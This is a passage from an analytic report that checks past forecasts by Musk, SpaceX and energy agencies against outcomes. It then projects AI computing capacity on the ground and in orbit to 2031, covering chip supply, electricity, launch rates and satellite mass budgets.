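Musk's statements about Colossus 2 were further off, though still by months. In January 2026, he said the site had reached a gigawatt and would reach 1.5 gigawatts in April. Epoch AI's figure for early November, 946 megawatts of IT power, implies about 1.2 gigawatts of facility power. The later figure of 1,246 megawatts implies about 1.6 gigawatts, so the site probably passed 1.5 gigawatts in November. If Musk meant IT power, the site still hadn't reached 1.5 gigawatts.

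Dojo, the AI supercomputer that Tesla designed around its own chips, fared much worse. In mid-2023 Tesla published a chart projecting that its computing power would reach 100 exaflops by October 2024, equal to about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. In July 2024 Musk expected the first Dojo system to provide about 8,000 H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Tesla disbanded the Dojo team in August 2025, and Musk called the design a dead end. Tesla bought large numbers of Nvidia chips in the meantime, and the chart did not clearly separate them from Dojo, so it's hard to calculate a fair ratio between forecast and actual capacity. In January 2026 Musk said Tesla would revive the project, this time for computing in space.

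### Starship against its schedule

At an event in Texas on 28 September 2019, Musk said that he wanted Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, to reach orbit within six months. It first did so seven years later, on 28 September 2026. All 13 earlier flights had been suborbital, meaning they did not enter a lasting orbit around the Earth (Boyle, 2026, *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*). Aviation Week's *Starship Reaches Orbit, Deploys Next-Gen Starlinks* (2026) describes the flight as the culmination of a decade of development.

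The flight delivered Starship's first substantial payload to orbit, 26 of the new V3 Starlink satellites. According to SpaceX's account in David (2026, *SpaceX Report*), one of the upper stage's six engines shut down early, and the other five burned longer to compensate. The company ended the mission after nearly two orbits. The next flight, on 13 November, delivered another 26 satellites, but Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test* (2026) reported that the booster missed its planned catch at the launch tower and came down in the Gulf of Mexico.

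SpaceX has also overestimated how often Starship would fly. In November 2024 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said she would not be surprised to see 400 Starship launches over the next four years. Starship flew ten times in the first two of those years. The pace has picked up a little since the current version of the rocket made its debut in May 2026. The 13th flight was on 24 July (Boyle, 2026, *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact*), the 14th came 66 days later, and the 15th came 46 days after that. At the shorter interval SpaceX would make about eight flights a year, whereas Musk's million tons a year would take 10,000 flights of 100 tons each.

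Payload forecasts have also slipped. In 2024 Musk said the third version of Starship (V3) would carry more than 200 tons. SpaceX now says V3 is designed for 100 tons, with later generations intended to double that. The company's prospectus says one launch should be able to carry up to 60 Starlink V3 satellites. The first two orbital flights carried 26 each, or about 43 tons if 60 satellites weigh about 100 tons. These were test flights, and SpaceX may have chosen to fly them partly empty, so they don't establish the rocket's limit.

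Falcon Heavy, SpaceX's previous large rocket, was also years late. In April 2011 the company planned its first launch for 2013, but it flew in February 2018. SpaceX did meet the target in its June 2026 prospectus, which was for Starship to carry its first payload to orbit in the second half of that year. That target was only months away, and Starship had already flown 12 times.

### Starlink and Teledesic

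Starlink is the best evidence that SpaceX can meet a large target in orbit. In January 2015 Musk said the network would take about five years to begin service, and service began in 2020. In 2018 the US communications regulator licensed 4,425 satellites and required SpaceX to launch all of them by March 2027. A year before that deadline, SpaceX had about 9,600 satellites in orbit, more than twice as many. Later in 2018 the regulator approved another 7,518 satellites for lower orbits, which brought the plan to almost 12,000 by late 2027. SpaceX had reached 80% of that total with more than a year and a half left. It changed the design and the orbits along the way, so the satellites it launched do not exactly match either licence.

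Starlink's business grew more slowly than its satellite fleet. In a 2015 presentation to investors, SpaceX projected Starlink revenue of almost $12 billion in 2022. The Wall Street Journal later reported that revenue that year was $1.4 billion. In internal projections that the newspaper published in 2017, SpaceX expected more than $30 billion in revenue and more than 40 million subscribers in 2025. SpaceX reports 2025 revenue of $11.4 billion for its connectivity business, and about 10.3 million subscribers at the end of March 2026.

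That revenue is close to what SpaceX had promised investors for 2022. The company took about ten years to reach a level it had expected to reach in seven. The forecast overstated 2022 revenue by a factor of eight, but it was only about three years early about where the business was heading.

Teledesic, an earlier satellite internet company whose backers included Bill Gates, planned in 1994 to build a network of 840 satellites and begin service in 2001. It later cut the design to 288 larger satellites, launched one test satellite in 1998 and suspended work in 2002 without starting service. A forecaster who looked only at Starlink would miss projects like this, which end before their delay can be measured.

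### Errors of scale and errors of timing

The first table compares each forecast with the outcome on the date it was made for. The EPA row uses Koomey's reconstruction for 2010, and the row for world AI capacity is provisional because its outcome is itself a short projection.

| Forecast made | Quantity | Horizon | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, Teledesic | Satellites in service in 2001 | 7 years | 840 | 0 | 0 |
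| 2007, EPA | US data-centre electricity in 2010 | 3 years | 108 TWh | 67–86 TWh | 0.62–0.79 |
| 2015, SpaceX | Starlink revenue in 2022 | 7 years | $12 billion | $1.4 billion | 0.12 |
| 2015, SpaceX | Starlink revenue in 2025 | 10 years | $30 billion | $11.4 billion | 0.38 |
| 2016, Berkeley laboratory | US data-centre electricity in 2018 | 2 years | 72 TWh | 76 TWh | 1.06 |
| Start of 2024, analysts | Large cloud companies' investment in 2024 (2023 = 100) | 1 year | 120 | Over 150 | Over 1.25 |
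| June 2024, Aschenbrenner | Largest AI cluster in 2026 | 2 years | 1 million H100e | At least 1.02 million | At least 1.0 |
| Start of 2025, analysts | Large cloud companies' investment in 2025 (2024 = 100) | 1 year | 120 | Over 150 | Over 1.25 |
| March 2025, Crusoe | Abilene facility power in mid-2026 | 15 months | 1.2 GW | 1.1 GW in late 2026 | 0.9 |
| April 2025, *AI 2027* | World AI capacity at end of 2026 | 20 months | 41 million H100e | 33–42 million | 0.8–1.0 |

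The second table shows how long events took. All five forecasts come from Musk or SpaceX. Where a forecast gave a period, the table uses the end of that period, which is the most generous reading.

| Forecast made | Event | Years forecast | Years taken | Ratio of time taken to time forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | Falcon Heavy flies | 2.7 | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| January 2015 | Starlink begins service | 5 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
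| September 2019 | Starship reaches orbit | 0.5 | 7.0 | 14 |
| January 2026 | Colossus 2 reaches 1.5 GW | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3 |
| June 2026 | Starship delivers a payload to orbit | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

When growth runs behind a forecast, the same error can be described as a delay or as an overestimate. For example, a quantity that doubles every year and runs two years behind schedule will be a quarter of the forecast amount on the original date. A forecaster should therefore correct either the date or the amount, because correcting both would count the same delay twice.

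US data centres' annual electricity use probably reached the 108 terawatt-hours in the EPA's 2007 study around 2020, a decade later than the study implied. By then AI servers, which the study did not cover, were driving the growth, so describing the forecast as right but ten years late would overstate how well its method worked.

Ratios can also exaggerate short delays and understate long ones. Starship's ratio of 14 is partly due to its very short forecast of six months. Starship was 6.5 years late and the other rocket was 4.1 years late, a much smaller difference than between their ratios of 14 and 2.5. For a new rocket, adding years to the forecast is probably more sensible than multiplying it.

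### Forecasts and announcements

Teledesic's plan, Starlink's revenue projections and the $500 billion figure for Stargate helped persuade people to invest. Such announcements describe what could happen if the money, equipment and customers all arrive, so forecasters should usually treat them as close to an upper limit. The electricity studies and the *AI 2027* forecast were attempts to estimate what would happen, and their errors were either small or in both directions.

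Announcements and forecasts are not always easy to separate, since a company's announcement can also be a reasonable forecast. Crusoe was already building at Abilene when it gave its date, and investors can sue a company if its prospectus misleads them. Musk's February prediction had neither safeguard, so it belongs with the announcements.

### Adjustment factors

| Kind of forecast | Suggested adjustment | Sample |
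|---|---|---|
| Ground capacity, electricity or investment, from people who are not building it | Keep the central estimate. Allow a factor of 1.4 either way at three years and 1.75 to 3 at five | 6 forecasts, one provisional |
| A ground site already under construction | Add about six months | 2 sites |
| First flight of a new large rocket | Add 4 to 6.5 years | 2 rockets |
| Revenue of a new satellite network | Multiply by 0.1 to 0.4, and allow for complete failure | 2 networks, one of which failed |
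| Any date from Musk or SpaceX | Multiply the time by 2.5 | 5 forecasts, ranging from 0.6 to 14 |

The six independent forecasts for the ground have a median ratio close to 1, so they don't justify moving a central estimate up or down. The factor of 1.4 comes from the EPA forecast, which had the largest error of the six. If that error had kept growing at the same rate for five years, it would have reached about 1.75. The error would reach the upper value of 3 if analysts underestimated growth by 25% every year for five years, as they did for investment in 2024 and 2025. Capacity that grows 2.5-fold every year would also be about three times as large after five years as capacity that doubles every year.

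These ranges are probably too narrow for 2031. All the AI computing forecasts that can be checked so far had short horizons, and the boom continued throughout the period, so the sample contains no AI crash. It includes only one recession, which helped make the 2007 forecast wrong and came when the industry was growing far more slowly than AI computing is now.

The launch factors have the opposite bias. People remember Musk's prediction for Starship because it was so wrong, and nobody has kept a complete list of the dates SpaceX has met. Most events in the timing table are also first achievements, while the February prediction requires SpaceX to manufacture and launch very large numbers of satellites. Starlink is the only comparable case, and it began service nearly on time.

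Multiplying Musk's five years by 2.5 moves his prediction from February 2031 to mid-2038. Starlink's 1.2 would move it only to early 2032, and the choice between those dates depends on a sample of five.

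## Projecting capacity on the ground to 2031

Data centres on the ground will probably have about 300 gigawatts of installed IT power at the end of 2031, roughly eight times as much as at the end of 2026. Reasonable low and high estimates are 110 and 490 gigawatts. If capacity kept growing at its recent rate, it would exceed 1,000 gigawatts, but chip factories, power suppliers and investors are unlikely to support that growth for five years.

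### Extending the trend

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It fitted this trend to the H100e sold in each quarter, although the wording suggests total capacity. Its earlier figure, 2.3-fold a year since 2019, was for the total computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips. The two figures differ in what they measure, which makers they cover and when they start, so the higher one does not show that growth sped up.

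If sales grow at a constant rate for long enough, the stock grows at the same rate, because recent sales make up most of it. But Epoch AI found that growth in quarterly additions slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The 3.3 figure averages the surge after ChatGPT's release with the slower years since, so 2.5 is a better starting point. Growth may have slowed further in 2026, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive.

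Growth in gigawatts is slower, because newer chips do more computing per watt:

growth in power = growth in H100e / growth in H100e per watt

In early 2022 Nvidia's main AI chip, the A100, needed about 1,270 watts of rated chip power for each H100e. The mix Nvidia was selling in late 2025 needed about 530, so computing per watt improved by 26% a year. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, which implies an improvement of 43% a year. The rate for OpenAI's fleet is between these two, since its computing grew about fourfold each year while its power tripled.

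With efficiency improving by 30% a year, sales that grow 2.5-fold a year in H100e grow about 1.9-fold in watts. A satellite survey that does not depend on chip sales gives a similar rate. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the capacity of data centres built for AI more than tripled in 18 months, a growth rate of at least 2.1-fold a year.

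| Yearly growth in H100e | What it describes | Yearly growth in watts | Implied stock at end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | Stock of Nvidia chips since 2019 | 1.8 | 680 GW |
| 2.5 | Quarterly sales since 2024 | 1.9 | 1,160 GW |
| 3.3 | Quarterly sales since 2022 | 2.5 | 3,800 GW |

The first row multiplies the 39 gigawatts expected at the end of 2026. The other two rows start from the 22 gigawatts that data centres will add during 2026 and assume chips last five years, so the stock is the sum of the additions from 2027 to 2031.

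A stock of 1,160 gigawatts would use about 9,200 terawatt-hours a year, a third of the electricity the world used in 2024. The 580 gigawatts added in 2031 alone would cost $22 to 29 trillion, at $38 to 50 billion per gigawatt. The trend could continue for another year or two, but a forecast for 2031 has to account for what would stop it.

### What chip factories can supply

Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography tools, which print the finest patterns on silicon wafers, are probably the slowest part of the supply chain to expand. The Dutch company ASML is their only maker. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, explained the limit to Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026. A gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers from the 3-nanometre process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and each wafer passes through an EUV tool about 20 times. With another 6,000 wafers from an older process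 and 170,000 wafers of memory, the total is about 2 million passes. One tool handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so making a gigawatt of chips a year occupies about three and a half tools.

He estimated that factories already had 250 to 300 of these tools, and that ASML would add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030. The world would then have about 700, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. But phones and ordinary computers need the same tools. The roughly 345 tools in place at the end of 2026 could in theory support about 100 gigawatts a year, while data centres are adding 22 gigawatts a year. If AI's share of the tools' output doubled by 2030, factories could supply about 90 gigawatts that year.

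This ceiling could be too low. The calculation leaves out improvements in ASML's tools, and the company has more than doubled the tools' capabilities since the first models. ASML's suppliers could also expand faster than they plan. Dylan Patel doubts they could do so quickly, because very few people know how to make the mirrors and light sources, but he says these companies have not really tried.

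Other parts of the chip supply are tighter for now. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips placed beside the processor, until at least the end of 2027. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, which take about two years to finish. Dylan Patel expects little new factory space before late 2027 or 2028. Until then, much of the extra memory for AI has to come from other products, and he projected that smartphone sales could fall from 1.1 billion a year to 500 or 600 million in 2027.

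Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* puts HBM sales at about $35 billion in 2025, including $11.2 billion in the last quarter. The AI chips sold that year needed roughly 13 gigawatts of IT power, which works out to about $2.7 billion of memory per gigawatt. At that ratio, the last quarter's rate of sales was enough for about 17 gigawatts a year. Output must have risen since then to support the 22 gigawatts of 2026.

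The same dataset covers packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. TSMC's packaging capacity should reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. If each wafer holds about 15 packages the size of a GB300, that is enough for 35 to 42 gigawatts a year. Capacity grew about 2.6-fold in 2024, 1.9-fold in 2025 and 1.4-fold in 2026. Some of that slowdown may be deliberate, because packaging is much easier to expand than chip fabrication, according to Dylan Patel.

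### Construction and money

Data centres are quicker to build than chip factories. The largest go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI, and Dylan Patel says Amazon has built some in eight months. Builders can therefore respond to changes in demand several times before 2031, although a shortage of electricians or transformers could slow them.

Whether financing will limit growth is harder to judge. The IEA reports that the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and expects them to invest 75% more in 2026, or about $700 billion. That buys 14 to 18 gigawatts if all of it goes to AI, and smaller owners pay for the rest of the new capacity. Epoch AI projected that investment by five of the largest American companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends on lenders and shareholders.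 In a case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers. Adding 100 gigawatts in 2031 would cost $3.8 to 5 trillion, five to seven times the $700 billion expected for 2026, and investors would pay for that only if AI revenue had grown enormously.

The table shows what each limit would allow at its current level. The rows for wafers, EUV tools, turbines and electricity assume that AI gets everything, so the practical limits are lower.

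| Limit | Latest figure | IT power it permits each year |
|---|---|---|
| EUV tools | About 345 at end of 2026 | 100 GW, rising to 200 GW in 2030 |
| 3-nanometre wafers | 445,000 a quarter at end of 2025 | 32 GW |
| Packaging | 90,000–110,000 wafers a month at end of 2026 | 35–42 GW |
| High-bandwidth memory | $11.2 billion a quarter at end of 2025 | 17 GW |
| Gas turbines | 60–70 GW made each year | 27–41 GW |
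| Growth in world electricity supply | About 1,000 TWh a year | 125 GW |
| Construction | Under two years per site | At least 22 GW, with no clear ceiling |
| Finance | About $700 billion in 2026 | 14–18 GW, plus smaller owners |

The table has no row for grid connections because nobody publishes a worldwide count of them. The electricity row is used instead, but it overstates the power available to data centres, which can use new power only where they can connect to it. Memory and money are the tightest limits in 2026. Both can loosen by 2029, when EUV tools and electricity become more important.

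### Will electricity stop growth on the ground?

Musk was right about turbines. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reported that GE Vernova, one of the three main makers, had orders for 53 gigawatts and reservations for another 63. It was making 20 gigawatts a year, which should rise to 30 in 2030. Siemens Energy planned to deliver 15 to 16 gigawatts in 2026, and EUCI put its waiting time at about three years. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) gives an industry-wide wait of five years, so a turbine ordered now might arrive in 2031. Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that orders had reached 110 gigawatts, while factories could make 60 to 70 a year.

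The IEA calculates that a data centre that generates its own electricity from gas needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it uses. After allowing for this extra capacity, cooling and other site loads, the world's entire annual production of turbines would support only 27 to 41 gigawatts of IT power. The IEA expects data centres to have just 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation by 2030.

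Connecting to the grid is slow as well. According to the IET, a British engineering institution, 140 proposed data centres in the UK could need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country's peak demand. Queues like this overstate real demand because developers never build many of the projects they propose, but serious projects still have to wait behind the others. Local opposition to data centres is also growing, according to the IEA, as concerns about affordability and the environment rise. Some developers will move their projects elsewhere, which takes time.

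The first argument against Musk's claim is that turbines are a small part of a data centre's cost. Energy Central gives a projected turbine price of $600 per kilowatt. A gigawatt of IT power needs about 2 gigawatts of turbines, which would cost $1.2 billion, or about 3% of the cost of the data centre. Builders can therefore afford less efficient alternatives. Dylan Patel lists converted aircraft engines, truck and ship engines, and fuel cells, and says about ten companies make suitable piston engines. He expects data centres to grow from 3 or 4% of US electricity use to 10% by 2028.

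Solar panels with batteries avoid the wait for turbines. The world has been installing more than 500 gigawatts of panels a year. At an average of 25% of their rated output, these would supply about 125 gigawatts. Most of those panels already have other buyers, and the sites need land and large batteries, but the solar supply chain is far bigger than the one for turbines.

Existing power plants also have spare capacity, because utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks. Dylan Patel thinks batteries and backup plants for those hours could free 20% of the US grid for data centres. Average US use is 500 gigawatts, so that would be 100 gigawatts, enough for about 77 gigawatts of IT power. His estimate seems optimistic, since local lines are often full even when power plants have capacity to spare. The IEA similarly recommends letting data centres connect sooner if they agree to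 reduce their demand when the grid is under strain.

China has enough electricity but too few chips, the opposite of the problem Musk described. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 went to the United States and only about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. One of China's largest AI sites, Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Musk excluded China when he said electricity supply was nearly flat, but his prediction covers all AI on Earth. If Chinese manufacturers learn to make many more good chips, total capacity on the ground could grow quickly without any new power plants in America.

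Stratechery quotes TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, as saying that customers told him silicon was their bottleneck because they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier. This is weak evidence on its own, since customers who want more chips have a reason to tell their supplier that chips are the bottleneck, but it is consistent with the memory shortage.

Electricity will delay many sites and make them more expensive, but chips and money will probably limit the world's total computing capacity more until at least 2028. After that, Musk's argument becomes stronger. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report* gives the IEA's forecast that world electricity demand will grow 3.6% a year to 2030, or about 115 gigawatts of average power each year. If factories made 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year, running each year's chips would take about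 180 gigawatts on average, more than all of that growth. So electricity could stop growth on the ground if chips became plentiful enough.

### Published forecasts in one unit

Most official forecasts give annual electricity use for all data centres. Dividing terawatt-hours by 8.76 gives average gigawatts. Dividing that by 0.7 to account for average utilisation, and by 1.3 to account for cooling and other site loads, gives installed IT power.

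The IEA expects all data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, and AI-focused data centres to triple their use over the same period. Scientific American's *Data Centers Will Use Twice as Much Energy by 2030* reports the agency's estimate that AI used 15% of data-centre energy in 2024, about 62 terawatt-hours. The IEA says AI-focused data centres used 50% more in 2025, which would be about 93 terawatt-hours. Tripling that gives 280 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 35 gigawatts of IT power.

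Data centres will have about that much by the end of 2026, according to the chip sales data. The two sources agree about 2025, when 93 terawatt-hours corresponds to an average of about 12 gigawatts, but they differ on growth. The IEA figures imply 25% a year, while the chip sales data show capacity more than doubling in 2026 alone. Even if AI accounted for all the growth in data-centre electricity use, the IEA's forecast would allow only about 70 gigawatts. Either many chips will sit idle or the IEA's forecast is much too low, and the IEA's own satellite survey suggests the latter.

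In 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast that US data centres would use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2028. If computing other than AI continues to use about 130 terawatt-hours, that leaves 195 to 450 for AI. Dividing by the American share of 72% gives a rough world figure.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that if past trends continued, the largest AI supercomputer in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion in hardware. The paper doesn't forecast world capacity, but Colossus 2 has about 3% of the world's IT power. If the leader in 2030 had the same share, the world would have about 200 gigawatts.

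| Source | Published figure | World AI capacity, IT power |
|---|---|---|
| IEA | AI-focused electricity use triples from 2025 to 2030 | 35 GW in 2030 |
| IEA, if AI takes all the growth | 950 TWh for all data centres in 2030 | 70 GW in 2030 |
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | 325–580 TWh for US data centres in 2028 | 34–78 GW in 2028 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Largest system needs 9 GW in 2030 | About 200 GW in 2030 |
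| Dylan Patel, upper limit | 200 GW of chips a year by 2030 | About 440 GW in 2030 |

The last row assumes that additions rise steadily from 22 gigawatts in 2026 to 200 in 2030. The electricity forecasts are far below the others, partly because they assume delays in supplying power and partly because they were published before most of 2026's growth.

### The range for 2031

The three cases below all start from the 22 gigawatts added in 2026. In each, chips last five years and few go to orbit. The outcome has roughly a 10% chance of falling below the low value and roughly a 10% chance of exceeding the high one, though these chances are judgements rather than calculations.

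| Case | Yearly growth in additions | Addition in 2031 | Stock at end of 2031 | Stock in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 22 GW | 110 GW | 0.3 billion |
| Middle | 35% | 99 GW | 300 GW | 0.9 billion |
| High | 55% | 197 GW | 490 GW | 1.7 billion |

In the low case, investors stop increasing their spending and owners install as much each year as they did in 2026. The stock still nearly triples because so much was installed in 2026. In the middle case, AI uses a little over a third of the world's EUV capacity in 2030. Of the 99 gigawatts added in 2031, 22 replace old chips, and the other 77 would use about 60% of the yearly growth in electricity that the IEA expects. The high case requires nearly all the EUV tools or much faster ones, and electricity supply would have to grow well beyond the IEA's forecast.

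Most of the spread among the three results comes from the growth rate, which depends on whether AI earns enough to justify spending trillions of dollars a year. The starting point matters less. If chips take two quarters to enter service instead of one, the 2026 addition was about 18 gigawatts and all three results fall by about a fifth. If chips last six years, the middle case gains 22 gigawatts. The date chosen for the comparison matters more than either of these assumptions, since the middle case has only about 220 gigawatts at the end of 2030, just before the fifth anniversary of Musk's interview.

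### Chips for orbit come from the same supply

When chips are the limit, launching a gigawatt of them adds a gigawatt to one side of Musk's comparison and removes one from the other. The ratio he predicted would exceed 1 is

ratio = O / (T − O − P)

where T is the power of all AI chips that enter service from 2027 to 2031, O is the part that enters service in orbit during 2031, and P is the part launched earlier.

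In the middle case, T is about 300 gigawatts. If SpaceX launched every AI chip made for 2031, 99 gigawatts would go to orbit and about 200 would remain on the ground, a ratio of 0.5. To raise the ratio to 1, SpaceX would also have to launch about half of the chips made for the previous four years. In the high case, the ratio would be 0.67, and SpaceX would have to launch a third of the earlier chips to reach 1. In the low case, the ratio would be 0.25.

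The effect is weaker if electricity is the limit, because SpaceX could then launch chips that would otherwise sit in warehouses. If SpaceX launches 50 of 300 gigawatts of chips in 2031, and those chips would have worked on the ground, the ratio is 50 to 250, or 0.20. If the ground could have reached 300 gigawatts without them, the ratio is 50 to 300, or 0.17. Idle chips would make it easier for SpaceX to buy hardware, but they alone would not bring the prediction much closer to coming true.

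SpaceX could also make its own chips at Terafab, a factory it is planning with Tesla in Grimes County, Texas. *Everything's bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026) reports a first phase costing $16.8 billion and a goal of more than a terawatt of computing a year, for use on Earth and in space. Manufacturing Dive (2026) had earlier reported an initial cost of $55 billion, rising to as much as $119 billion with later phases. Musk hopes for volume production in 2028, a schedule he called "very aggressive", according to *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). His timelines usually stretch by a factor of 2.5. Applying that factor to the time between his announcement and mid-2028 gives early 2031.

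24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon's Terafab Is Moving at "Light Speed"* (2026) gives targets of 100,000 wafers a month at first and a million at full scale, though Musk has since softened some of these figures. Terafab is meant to make both memory and processors. If it does, a million wafers a month would supply about 50 gigawatts a year by Dylan Patel's figures for Rubin, and the first stage would supply about 5. Even if Terafab bought all its memory elsewhere, a million wafers a month would supply about 200 gigawatts a year, a fifth of its goal. Peddie's *Tesla, SpaceX bet big on Terafab* adds that some of the output will be chips for robots.

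Dylan Patel thinks Musk could put up the building in a year or two but would need much longer to develop a manufacturing process. Terafab is licensing one from Intel, which should help. It would still need EUV tools, and making a terawatt of chips a year would take about 3,500 of them, five times as many as the world is likely to have in 2030. Any tools Terafab buys would be unavailable to TSMC and the memory makers, so some of its chips would still displace chips for use on the ground.

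The same limit applies to Musk's absolute figure of a few hundred gigawatts a year. If ASML adds another 100 tools in 2031, the world's factories could make about 230 gigawatts of AI chips that year. Launching 300 gigawatts would take more chips than the factories could make, unless the tools became much faster or each wafer supported more power.

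## Projecting capacity in orbit to 2031: launches, satellites and power

Rockets will probably put about half a gigawatt of working AI capacity into orbit during 2031. Reasonable low and high estimates are 0.02 and 9 gigawatts. This range is far wider than the range for capacity on the ground because no company has yet launched a full-sized AI satellite, so nearly every input is a guess.

The calculation itself is simple:

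annual addition = flights × payload × specific power × share that works

Payload is the mass of satellites on each flight, in tons. Specific power is the computing power of a complete satellite divided by its mass. One watt per kilogram equals one kilowatt per ton. The last term removes satellites that fail, satellites still in testing at the end of the year, and satellites that only relay data.

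### SpaceX's own case

Launching Musk's 100 gigawatts a year at 100 kilowatts per ton would mean putting a million tons into orbit annually, or 10,000 flights of 100 tons each. A rocket would have to take off every 53 minutes all year. If each upper stage flew once a week, SpaceX would need about 190 of them.

If Musk's "few hundred gigawatts" means 300, the same arithmetic gives 3 million tons and 30,000 flights a year, or 82 a day. SpaceX hopes later versions of Starship will carry 200 tons, which would halve the number of flights.

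A million tons is 135 times the roughly 7,400 tons that SpaceX had launched in its entire history by the end of March 2026, on about 650 flights. Falcon 9, the company's main rocket, had flown about 620 times in nearly 16 years.

Musk's case also makes no allowance for losses. If launches double every year, the three months of tests assumed earlier and a 5% failure rate would reduce the capacity entering service in a year to about 80% of the capacity launched that year. The payload could also be less than 100 tons. SpaceX says in its prospectus that payload capacity is theoretical and that the real figure varies with the trajectory. Rockets bound for sun-synchronous orbits get no help from the Earth's rotation, so they carry less than they could to an orbit nearer the equator.

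But the number most open to doubt is the 100 kilowatts per ton.

### What a kilowatt of computing weighs in orbit

At 100 kilowatts per ton, each kilowatt of computing can have only 10 kilograms of spacecraft, including chips, solar panels, radiators, frame, engines and fuel. A GB200 rack on the ground weighs about 1.4 tons and draws about 132 kilowatts, so the rack alone takes up all 10 kilograms. Engineers can remove a lot of its steel because a rack in orbit doesn't have to support its own weight, but they then have to add the rest of the spacecraft.

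Turyshev (2026), at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, analyzed these parts in *Orbital Data Centers*. The estimate below uses the same approach and mostly the same ranges.

A satellite in a dawn-to-dusk orbit needs about 1.19 watts of solar panels for each watt of IT power, by the formula and values given earlier. Arrays on existing spacecraft produce between 30 and 165 watts per kilogram, counting the mass of the supports and the mechanism that unfolds them. At 100 watts per kilogram, the array alone weighs 12 kilograms per kilowatt of computing, which exceeds Musk's mass budget.

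In an ordinary low orbit, a satellite needs a larger array and enough batteries to work through more than half an hour of darkness. Together the panels and batteries would weigh about 28 kilograms per kilowatt, twice as much as in the dawn-to-dusk orbit. This could matter for SpaceX, which asked its regulator for orbits inclined at 30 degrees as well as sun-synchronous ones.

Then comes the radiator. At 60 °C and an emissivity of 0.9, the equation for radiated heat gives about 630 watts per square metre of surface. A panel radiating from both faces sheds about 1.25 kilowatts per square metre, so 150 kilowatts needs about 120 square metres. That ignores heat coming in. Turyshev's version of the equation includes it:

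A = P / (εησT⁴ − q)

Here η is the share of the radiator's view that is open to cold space rather than blocked by other parts of the satellite, and q is the heat each square metre absorbs from the Sun, the Earth and the satellite itself. If η is 0.85 and the absorbed heat is a fifth of what the radiator emits, each face gets rid of only about 430 watts per square metre. Pumps and conversion losses add about 5% to the heat. The panel for a 150-kilowatt satellite then has to grow from 120 to about 185 square metres. Turyshev's base case, 2,500 square metres of radiating surface per megawatt, gives almost the same area if both faces radiate.

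Raising the radiator's temperature from 77 to 112 °C would cut its area by about a third, but processors wear out faster and waste more power when they run hotter. The chance that a radiator avoids punctures falls exponentially with its area and time in orbit, so designers have to divide the coolant loop into sections that valves can seal off, and the valves add weight. Turyshev allows 2 to 10 kilograms per square metre of radiating surface for all this.

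The mass of the rest of the satellite is harder to derive from physics. Turyshev gives a budget for a 100-kilowatt satellite, with 200 to 700 kilograms for structure and 300 to 2,000 for the computer's packaging and coolant loop. The table converts these figures into kilograms per kilowatt of IT power, using solar arrays that produce 165, 100 and 60 watts per kilogram and batteries that cover eclipses of 0, 10 and 20 minutes.

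| Part, in kg per kW of IT power | Light | Middle | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar array | 7 | 12 | 20 |
| Batteries | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Radiator | 5 | 12 | 25 |
| Computer, packaging and coolant loop | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| Structure | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Propulsion and fuel | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Steering, communications and shielding | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 19 | 46 | 88 |
| Specific power | 53 kW per ton | 22 kW per ton | 11 kW per ton |

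Turyshev's own total is 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt, or 17 to 29 kilowatts per ton. One worked example, with 20 computing satellites and four more to relay data to the ground, comes to 49 kilograms per kilowatt, close to the middle column.

Even the light column, which takes the best value for every part, reaches only about half of Musk's 100 kilowatts per ton. To reach his figure, SpaceX would have to halve the weight of every part again. This is physically possible, but it would be a large advance on anything in Turyshev's survey. Thinner solar cells and hotter radiators would both help, and a company that builds thousands of identical satellites can justify the engineering work needed to shave grams from each one.

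### AI1 and satellites that have flown

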